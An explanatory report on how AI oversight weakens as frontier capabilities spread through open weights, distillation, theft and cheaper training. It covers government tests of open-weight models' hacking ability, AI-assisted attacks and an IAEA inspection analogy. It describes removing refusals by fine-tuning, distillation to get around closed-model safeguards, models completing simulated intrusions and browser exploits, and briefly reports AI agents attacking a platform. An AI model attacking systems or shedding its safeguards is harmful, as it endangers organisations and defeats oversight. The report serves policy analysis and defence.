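# Adapting AI oversight when dangerous capabilities spread beyond a few developers

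## Why AI oversight depends on a few developers, and how capability spreads

Oversight of advanced AI is the mix of tests, reports, laws and company rules that governments and outside experts use to try to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The most common concerns are that AI will help people with biological weapons or with attacks on computer networks. In late 2026, most of this oversight runs through frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies test their models, let some outsiders examine them, publish reports on the risks, and decide who may use them. This oversight depends on dangerous abilities staying with these companies, but similar abilities now reach other people within months. Weapons inspectors, intelligence agencies and export controllers faced a comparable change after 1991, when they went from watching one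 known rival for decades to dealing with many suppliers and small groups.

### What a model is, and who controls it

The core of an AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that "define a model's behaviour". A fairly short computer program uses the weights to turn a user's text into an answer. Training sets the weights. In the usual first stage, a computer feeds the model huge amounts of text, repeatedly checking how well it predicts the next fragment and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The arithmetic this takes is called training compute, and for the largest models it occupies data centres of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering a question with the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes little inference compute, but running thousands of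 copies at once still takes a lot of chips.

Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on chosen examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. These trained refusals, along with filters, monitoring and bans on users, are the model's safeguards. But anyone who has the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove the refusals.

Oversight therefore depends heavily on who holds the weights. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, which runs the model on the developer's computers and never releases the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change. Some of these models need specialised hardware and others fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), and most of the capable ones come from Chinese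 companies. Publishing the weights does not by itself make a model open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires, so outsiders can alter these models freely but cannot rebuild them from scratch.

### What today's oversight takes for granted

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) calls the assumptions behind current oversight the "Big Compute" paradigm. They start from the well-supported finding that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. If capability requires expensive compute, few companies can afford to train frontier models, so regulators have few companies to watch. The size of a training run also gives some warning of what a model may be able to do before anyone has used it. Lawmakers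 have built on this by setting compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a model's developer has legal duties. Chips are also physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so a government can count them, locate them and stop their sale.

Testing a model before release also requires the developer's consent, which can extend to broad internal access. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a frontier developer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw internal results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 people. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its August risk report. In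 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's private data to publicly qualify the company's own account, which is about as good as voluntary oversight gets. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential. The report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

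Other developers offer less. Özcan and colleagues call company safety efforts "fundamentally voluntary" and point to Meta, which published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. One company can put a model online even if another has judged that type of model too dangerous to publish.

After release, the developer of a closed model can still read the logs, ban a user, tighten a filter or switch the model off. Oversight depends on dangerous models coming from a few known and fairly cooperative firms, on testers having access before release, and on someone being able to intervene afterward. None of these conditions holds when a person downloads a model and modifies it at home.

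### How capability spreads

Kembery contrasts Big Compute with a "Proliferation" paradigm, in which models are smaller, easier to improve after release, often open-weight, and easier to train undetected. Several routes lead to this paradigm, and each weakens oversight in a different way, so a remedy for one may not address another.

Publishing a model's weights is the most obvious way for its capabilities to spread. People can copy the files, store them offline and pass them on, and the developer cannot recall them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can then work only at other chokepoints, meaning steps that many users must pass through and few suppliers control. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control over the files. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models,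 although the licence forbade it. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless. Kembery describes a model fine-tuned on racist posts that users downloaded almost 1,500 times before it was taken down.

Testers can still examine an open-weight model before publication, but their job is harder because they need to know what it can do once a stranger has removed its refusals and added better tools, possibly two years later. Kembery cites an estimate that better prompting and supporting software can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for under 1% of the cost. A model that was safe enough on the day of release can therefore become more dangerous afterwards, and there is no central copy to patch. Open-weight models are also capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka,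 2026) puts the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at 93 days in early December 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it at six to seven months for hacking skills.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on part of its ability at lower cost. Frontier developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used it to build a model called Alpaca for under $600, by fine-tuning an existing Meta model on text generated by an OpenAI model. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* records that they took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the recipe stayed online. Distillation gets around a closed model's main protection, the secrecy of its weights, because others can reproduce some of its ability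 from the outputs the developer sells. It also makes training compute a less reliable measure of danger, because the new model's total leaves out the compute used to train the old one. The new model may also lack the old one's safeguards.

Large-scale distillation has become a diplomatic dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and said that distillation had shortened their development times and cut their costs. In the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry expert who calls distillation widely adopted across the industry and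 the charges a way to hold China back. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and the newspaper a national one. They disagree about whether such distillation is permissible, but neither doubts that it is useful, which is what matters for oversight. Monitoring has some chance of working against distillation because a would-be distiller, unlike the user of a downloaded model, has to keep returning to the developer's service. The agencies advise companies to look for unusual volumes of use and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation.

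Training also gets cheaper without any copying. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language ability halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 13. Chips are improving too, and according to a forecast from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the combined effect would cut costs roughly a thousandfold over five years. Kembery calculates that training the best model of 2024 would then cost about as much in 2029 as a family car. This is an extrapolation, and Kembery warns that progress may hit unforeseen limits. If it even roughly holds, a fixed compute threshold will cover less of the danger every year, because developers will be able to train increasingly capable models just below it without breaking any rule. Cheaper training also makes it easier to hide undeclared activity, which is work that falls under an oversight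 regime but that nobody reports to it.

Very large training runs have been hard to hide because the chips had to be in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains why this is changing. In a common method, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, train it on their own share of the data, and then combine their adjustments. This used to require constant communication over very fast links. Newer algorithms reduce the traffic by a factor of up to 500, so an ordinary internet connection can handle it. A model called INTELLECT-1 was trained this way on chips on different continents, which exchanged updates once every 38 minutes.

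Kryś and colleagues separate two uses of the method that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation runs several distant data centres. Frontier developers already do this, largely because no single site can get enough electricity, and regulators can still identify who is responsible. Decentralised training pools chips from many contributors with no central coordinator, so regulators would have no large site to detect and no operator they could order to shut it down. The same algorithms would also let a developer split a large run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest job below the threshold. Decentralised training is for now the most speculative of the routes. The decentralised models of 2025 performed worse than other models of their size, no training system had yet worked without any central control, and the largest companies can adopt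 every improvement too.

Finally, theft immediately turns a closed model into an uncontrolled one. The nearest public case was a leak. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. After a public leak, everyone at least knows which model is out. If a thief kept quiet, regulators would still have accurate information about the model but would be wrong about who had it. Theft also skips the capability lag, because the thief gets a current frontier model, perhaps one that its developer has judged too dangerous to release. The developer's own security is the only part of oversight that addresses theft, and the Centre for Future Generations doubts that companies' promises about security are enough.

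### Whether the leaders' advantage will last

All of this would matter less if the largest developers kept moving far ahead of everyone else. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they cannot, even if they go on outspending everybody. A "meek" model is one built on a small fixed budget, $1,000 in their main example. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past models that relates training compute C to loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

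L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute reduces the 1.7, and ten times the compute shrinks the other term by only about 30%. Each year, better chips provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective, so $1,000 buys nearly four times as much effective compute as the year before. The leading developer gets the same gains and also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

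The leader pulls away at first. But both models' losses approach the same minimum, and once the leader is near it, extra spending lowers its loss very little while the meek model is still catching up. With the paper's figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending about 70 times as much. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, and the gap has fallen to about 0.09. The gap closes sooner for people who only want to run a model, since the price of inference at a given level of ability has been falling at least ninefold a year.

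The real-world data in the paper are mixed. Models that are cheap to run had come close to the best ones on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. They still conclude that there may be a "governance window", a period when a few organisations are well ahead and rules can target them, and that limits on compute alone will not stop the abilities from spreading once that period ends.

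The argument holds only if both sides are learning the same fixed thing, human text, because that is where the common floor comes from. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure what happens when models learn by trial and reward or from data they generate themselves, and both methods are now routine. The argument also requires that small differences in loss mean small differences in what a model can do. That may fail in a contest, where a slight edge can decide who wins, and in long tasks, where small error rates compound. Finally, the equations use the same 2.8 for everyone, which assumes that each improvement in algorithms reaches the person with $1,000 as fast as it reaches the leader.

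Evidence from late 2026 bears most heavily on that last assumption. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. If unreleased models find better algorithms and their developer keeps those to itself, other developers do not benefit from them. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) concludes that frontier developers' internal models are far ahead of open-weight ones and that the gap is probably widening. danielms works for a company that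 serves open-weight models, and so has some reason to see the danger elsewhere.

METR's figure is less certain than it seems. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tasks had clear right answers. The figure also measures one company's pace rather than its distance from the best open-weight model. Still, the lag between released models can be a few months while the lead among unreleased models grows, and both are probably true.

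Frontier developers' growing lead helps oversight less than one might hope. Suppose a certain level of AI skill is enough to guide someone through making a pathogen. The important date is when small actors, those with far less money and computing power than a frontier developer, reach that level. Falling costs bring that date closer however far the frontier has moved on. A lead gives defenders time and may give them better tools than attackers have, but the older capability remains available.

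### Why 1991 is the comparison

For four decades, the United States and its allies organised much of their intelligence and arms control around the Soviet Union, a single rival whose missiles they could count and whose government they could bargain with. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were left in four countries, and its weapons materials and scientists were in institutes that often could not pay their staff. The concern shifted from what one government might decide to do to who else might obtain weapons, materials or expertise, a problem that treaties with Moscow were poorly suited to address.

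Earlier the same year, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while regular inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. Nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not use nuclear material for weapons, had mainly covered what Iraq chose to report. AI oversight has both weaknesses, since it is organised around a few known developers and relies largely on what they disclose. The comparison is otherwise loose, because AI capability spreads gradually and mostly through ordinary business, and most of the people who receive it want it for harmless work. But the agencies of the 1990s had to rebuild themselves, and they left a long record of what worked.

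How much of that record applies to AI depends on the answers to four questions.

1. *Does the capability need a scarce physical input?* A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Kembery quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè, who observed that the wartime bomb project would have come to nothing had a few properties of atomic nuclei differed by a factor of two. Control of nuclear weapons rests on physical luck of the same sort. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips; running a copy of a smaller one may take a laptop.

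2. *Does the work leave traces an outsider can see?* The largest AI training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, by the figures of Kryś and colleagues, about as much as 80,000 households. Fine-tuning a downloaded model looks like any other computing job.

3. *Can it be taken back once spread?* Governments can buy up uranium and dismantle missiles. They cannot make a scientist forget, and copied weights are worse still, since they duplicate perfectly and never retire.

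4. *Can its holders be obliged or induced to cooperate?* States want trade and recognition, and companies want customers and licences, so both have something to lose. An anonymous person with a downloaded model has no such ties, although the firms that host models and rent out chips do.

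## Testing open-weight models for cyberattack ability, and preparing defenders

Outsiders have measured the capability lag more carefully for hacking than for any other dangerous ability. Hacking is fairly easy to test, because testers can let a model attack computers they own and see how far it gets. Defenders can use the months before an open-weight model catches up with a closed one to repair flaws in software.

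### How AISI measured the lag

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was AISI's first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. It covers GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek, two Chinese models that were then the open-weight models most likely to be best at hacking.

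The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years of experience in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI then matched open-weight models with closed models that had about the same average success rate and counted the months between their release dates.

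GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

The second test, "The Last Ones", was one long attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. Models started with a foothold in the network and had to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best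 models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI combined the two results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made less progress through it. For the short tasks, AISI compared costs only where both models in a pair succeeded every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12; Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. An attacker with a small budget could use that difference to try many more targets. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies' services, so its real costs may have differed from these figures.

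### Why the short tasks and the network gave different lags

A model that fails one short task loses a point and moves on, but on the network, a model that cannot get past step 12 never reaches the later steps, even if it could have done them all easily. Small differences in reliability also compound. As a rough illustration, a model that completes each step 98% of the time would finish all 32 steps in about 52% of runs, while one that completes each step 95% of the time would finish in about 19%. Real models can retry a failed step, so the true numbers would differ, but a long chain will still tend to separate models that perform similarly on single tasks.

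GLM-5.2's runs fit this pattern. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill needed at that point or could not sustain a long plan. Developers might fix a missing skill with a few weeks of extra training, while difficulty sustaining long plans would limit a model in every long attack. AISI also had far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and treats the seven-month figure as the weaker evidence.

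The two lags probably matter for different attackers. Someone who already knows how to hack can use a model for the difficult parts of an attack and join them up by hand, so the shorter lag matters. Someone without those skills needs a model that can carry out the whole attack.

Neither test shows how a model would do against a company that was defending itself. The simulated networks had no security staff or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, such as biology, from tests of hacking alone.

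AISI can measure how long open-weight models took to match a closed model only after they have matched it, which limits what the lag can predict. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The July study found that open-weight models had caught up with the closed models of February, but it could not establish how long they would take to catch up with those of April.

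### Kimi K3 and later tests

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched the next open-weight model, Kimi K3, on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the two published a preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), four days before that deadline.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 got through the whole network in one of its ten runs, which no publicly released model had done before April. AISI had recorded six complete runs in ten for a later version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5.

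Kimi K3, an open-weight model, took a little over three months to do what Mythos Preview had done first, so it had caught up if one success is enough. But it was still well behind in how often it succeeded. Ten runs are too few to say how far behind, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Unreliability is also weak protection when runs are cheap. At the prices AISI recorded for GLM-5.2, ten tries would cost less than $500, although in a real network nine failed break-ins might well alert someone.

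The other half of the test used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 recent flaws from V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into an exploit, a working method of attack, by passing a series of milestones. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports 76% for the leading American models. Those models reached the last milestone on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 never reached it.

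The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for this test, so the public could not easily get similar results from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker may find a weaker model that always attempts the attack more useful than a stronger one that usually refuses.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and poorly on exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few good examples of hacking. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. Even if the filters did limit Kimi K3's hacking ability, other developers can train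 that skill directly.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI tested the model in September and ranked it as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

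Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines, built new routes through the network and repaired its tools when they broke. Closed models began a similar progression on these scenarios about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

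Irregular also found that familiarity with well-known software can raise a model's score, a problem that affects many tests of this kind. In a separate exercise, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, remembering the original code helped the model, which could compare it with the altered version. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this. A model with a high score may therefore do worse on a company's private code. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory in the same way, so the problem probably distorts absolute scores more than it distorts the lag between open and closed models.

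### Whether the lag is still shrinking

Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, and measurements since then do not show it shrinking further. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, combined several hacking benchmarks into one index and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. In December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported AISI's current estimate as four to six months.

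| Reported | Source | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 on short tasks | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network | Just under 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 on an index of benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | KBY Technologies, citing AISI | Open-weight models in general | 4 to 6 |

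The estimates for models released in 2026 overlap and come from different tests, so the differences between them may mean nothing. Shorter estimates of the lag between models tend to rest on looser matches in ability. An article in Lawfare noted that Kimi 2.5 came out in late January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5. The article also cited an independent evaluation that found Kimi 2.5 competitive on structured security tasks. The same evaluation found it worse at discovering and exploiting flaws, which is most of what an attacker wants.

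The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays the same. If closed models start to improve faster, open-weight models that stay six months behind will fall further behind in what they can do. That seems to have happened after April. But it also means that when open-weight models catch up with the April models, their users will gain a lot of ability in a short time.

### The lag as preparation time

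AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. People who protect computer systems would get to use the best closed models first, so they could find and repair flaws before everyone else has a similar model without the safeguards. This works only if the lag is long enough to get access to the closed model, find the flaw, write a fix, and install it on the machines that need it.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.3's weights about 28 August, two weeks after announcing the model. If GLM-5.3 counts as matching Mythos Preview, defenders had only about 143 days to prepare.

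Suppose a security team gets access to Mythos Preview in April and finds a serious flaw in a hospital's booking software on 1 June. The software company takes six weeks to write and test a fix, and publishes it on 13 July. The hospital installs updates every eight weeks and gets to this one on 7 September. Everyone has worked at a fairly normal speed, but the hospital has still been exposed for ten days to anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3. If it had installed the fix within four weeks, it would have been safe with 18 days to spare. The people with early access have the least control over the final step, installing the fix.

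Publishing the fix creates another problem, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Security researchers call the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use that gap to attack the Firefox browser, whose developers publish repairs to its code before the next version ships. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours to build an attack, using only information that was public when each version came out.

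GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. On the most recent versions, the published repairs were not enough by themselves, and the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which repaired it on 27 October.

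The attacks were harder than the $1,000 figure suggests. The team spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and did not break in. Still, GLM-5.3 needed less than two days, while both browsers now ship updates weekly, which is faster than most software. A published fix also gives a model a large hint, so a model that could never have found the flaw unaided may then be able to exploit it. For such flaws, the useful preparation time ends when the fix is published, unless users install it almost immediately.

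### Early access in practice

Anthropic tried to use the lag this way when it released Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that the company withheld the model from commercial release and started Project Glasswing, which gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Judging how much safer anyone became would also require knowing how many of those vulnerabilities software makers had repaired by late August, and on how many machines the owners had installed the repairs.

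There is also some doubt about when open-weight models reached abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. Fasano and colleagues write that such models "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to stress the danger of its model. Barry's index can support either view, depending on the date from which the six-to-seven-month lag is counted. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the same result in late October as matching the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which would be March or April. At most, the evidence shows that by the end of August anyone could download a model able to do some of what had made Mythos Preview alarming.

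Z.ai objects to the whole arrangement. According to Baptista and Chen, it argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. The argument has some force, because firms outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to search their own code. They could benefit only from repairs to software that firms inside the project also used. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used them to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder. Access to a closed model can also end suddenly, as it did when a government order withdrew Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model.

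Z.ai gave selected security partners a much shorter period of early access, letting them test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models with the strongest exploit capabilities. Two weeks is long enough to look for faults in the model's safeguards, but hardly long enough to find flaws in other people's software, fix them and update the software. The safeguards also protect little once the weights are public, as CAISI noted of GLM-5.2.

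### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for cyber defence advice, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said attackers were using frameworks that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. These programs direct an AI model through an attack step by step. The most common was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

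Organisations in several sectors reported such incidents. Martin reports that the NCSC named five other frameworks and expects individual tools to come and go. The NCSC found that the frameworks work faster than human attackers who don't use them, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale.

The NCSC blamed the rise on hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets programs use a closed model, and an illegal reseller sells that access without the developer's permission, possibly through stolen or fraudulent accounts. The NCSC gave no breakdown between open models and resold access. It also did not link the rise to GLM-5.3, whose weights came out just before the rise began.

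A developer can still act against an attacker who uses resold access, but not against one who runs an open-weight model privately, and police can also pursue the reseller. However, the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare only against attackers who have to wait for an open-weight model. Someone who buys stolen access to a current closed model doesn't have to wait and is limited only by that model's safeguards.

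The NCSC's account complicates the case for preparation time, because the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that were not new. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, typically mistakes such as a forgotten password key or a service left open to the internet. Defenders did not need Mythos Preview to find these, and many had already had years to deal with them. AI had made it easy to search every organisation for such mistakes, so attackers now found the ones that had remained because nobody was looking. More months of early access for a few large firms would not have helped most of these victims.

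The attacks were at least easy to detect, because the frameworks try everything and generate a lot of activity. The NCSC warns that later ones may be harder to detect. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

### The next window

Closed models have already advanced further. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported a test on Zero Energy, a better-protected simulated network with no planted attack route. With their safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. KBY Technologies gives the median cost as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

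This network also had no security team watching it, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI's testers also have a timing problem, because Zero Energy took five months to build, about as long as the lag, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

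The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. The most recent tested model came out in November 2026, so a lag of four to six months would mean between March and May. The agency advises organisations to take anything off the internet that doesn't need to be there, and to patch the rest within hours of a fix being released. Owners of old systems that nobody can update or monitor should replace or remove them, and until then should assume that someone may already have broken in.

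## Nuclear inspection after Iraq's secret programme, 1991 to today

AISI could test Kimi K3 because its developer had announced it. Inspectors have a harder job when a company or government tells nobody what it is building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has worked on that problem since 1991, when it learned that Iraq had deceived it for years. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI might eventually need a similar agency. But the IAEA works very differently now than it did in 1990, when it had no methods for catching a state that lied.

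### How Iraq passed its inspections

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons promise to stay without them and accept nuclear safeguards. Before 1991, the checks covered only what the state declared. A government sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency turned the list into an inventory. Inspectors then visited to read the operators' records and measure what was there. Their sums were much like a shop's stocktaking:

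unaccounted-for material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of enriched uranium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, inspectors should find about 105 kg. Measurement errors explain small differences. If inspectors find only 97 kg, the state may have diverted 8 kg to a weapon.

This method can catch a government that takes material from its declared stock, but it misses material that was never declared. Iraq joined the treaty in the 1970s and agreed to declare all its nuclear material. Baute (2004) recounts in *Timeline IRAQ* that it then ran a secret weapons programme for a decade, mostly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre where inspectors were checking the declared material. The inspectors had no general right to enter the site's other buildings. Baute, who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, thinks the broader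 inspection powers introduced later would have made most of this impossible.

A fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was also secretly producing refined uranium ore, which Iraq had not declared. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that the United States knew about the plant and bombed it on the third night of the 1991 air campaign, while the IAEA knew nothing about it. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who became a deputy leader of the Iraq inspections, adds that European newspapers had often discussed Iraq's purchases of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The agency had no way to put such clues together. Governments had asked it only to verify declarations, because they assumed that treaty members would keep their promises.

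### The Action Team

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out in early 1991. That April, the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to let inspectors go anywhere, question anyone and read any document. The IAEA had to map the nuclear programme and then remove or destroy it, while a new UN commission dealt with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons.

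The IAEA began with an Action Team of three professionals, outside its normal structure. The team borrowed inspectors from the rest of the agency, and it borrowed specialists from member states because the IAEA employed almost nobody who understood bomb design or centrifuges. Iraq's opening declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the agency already knew.

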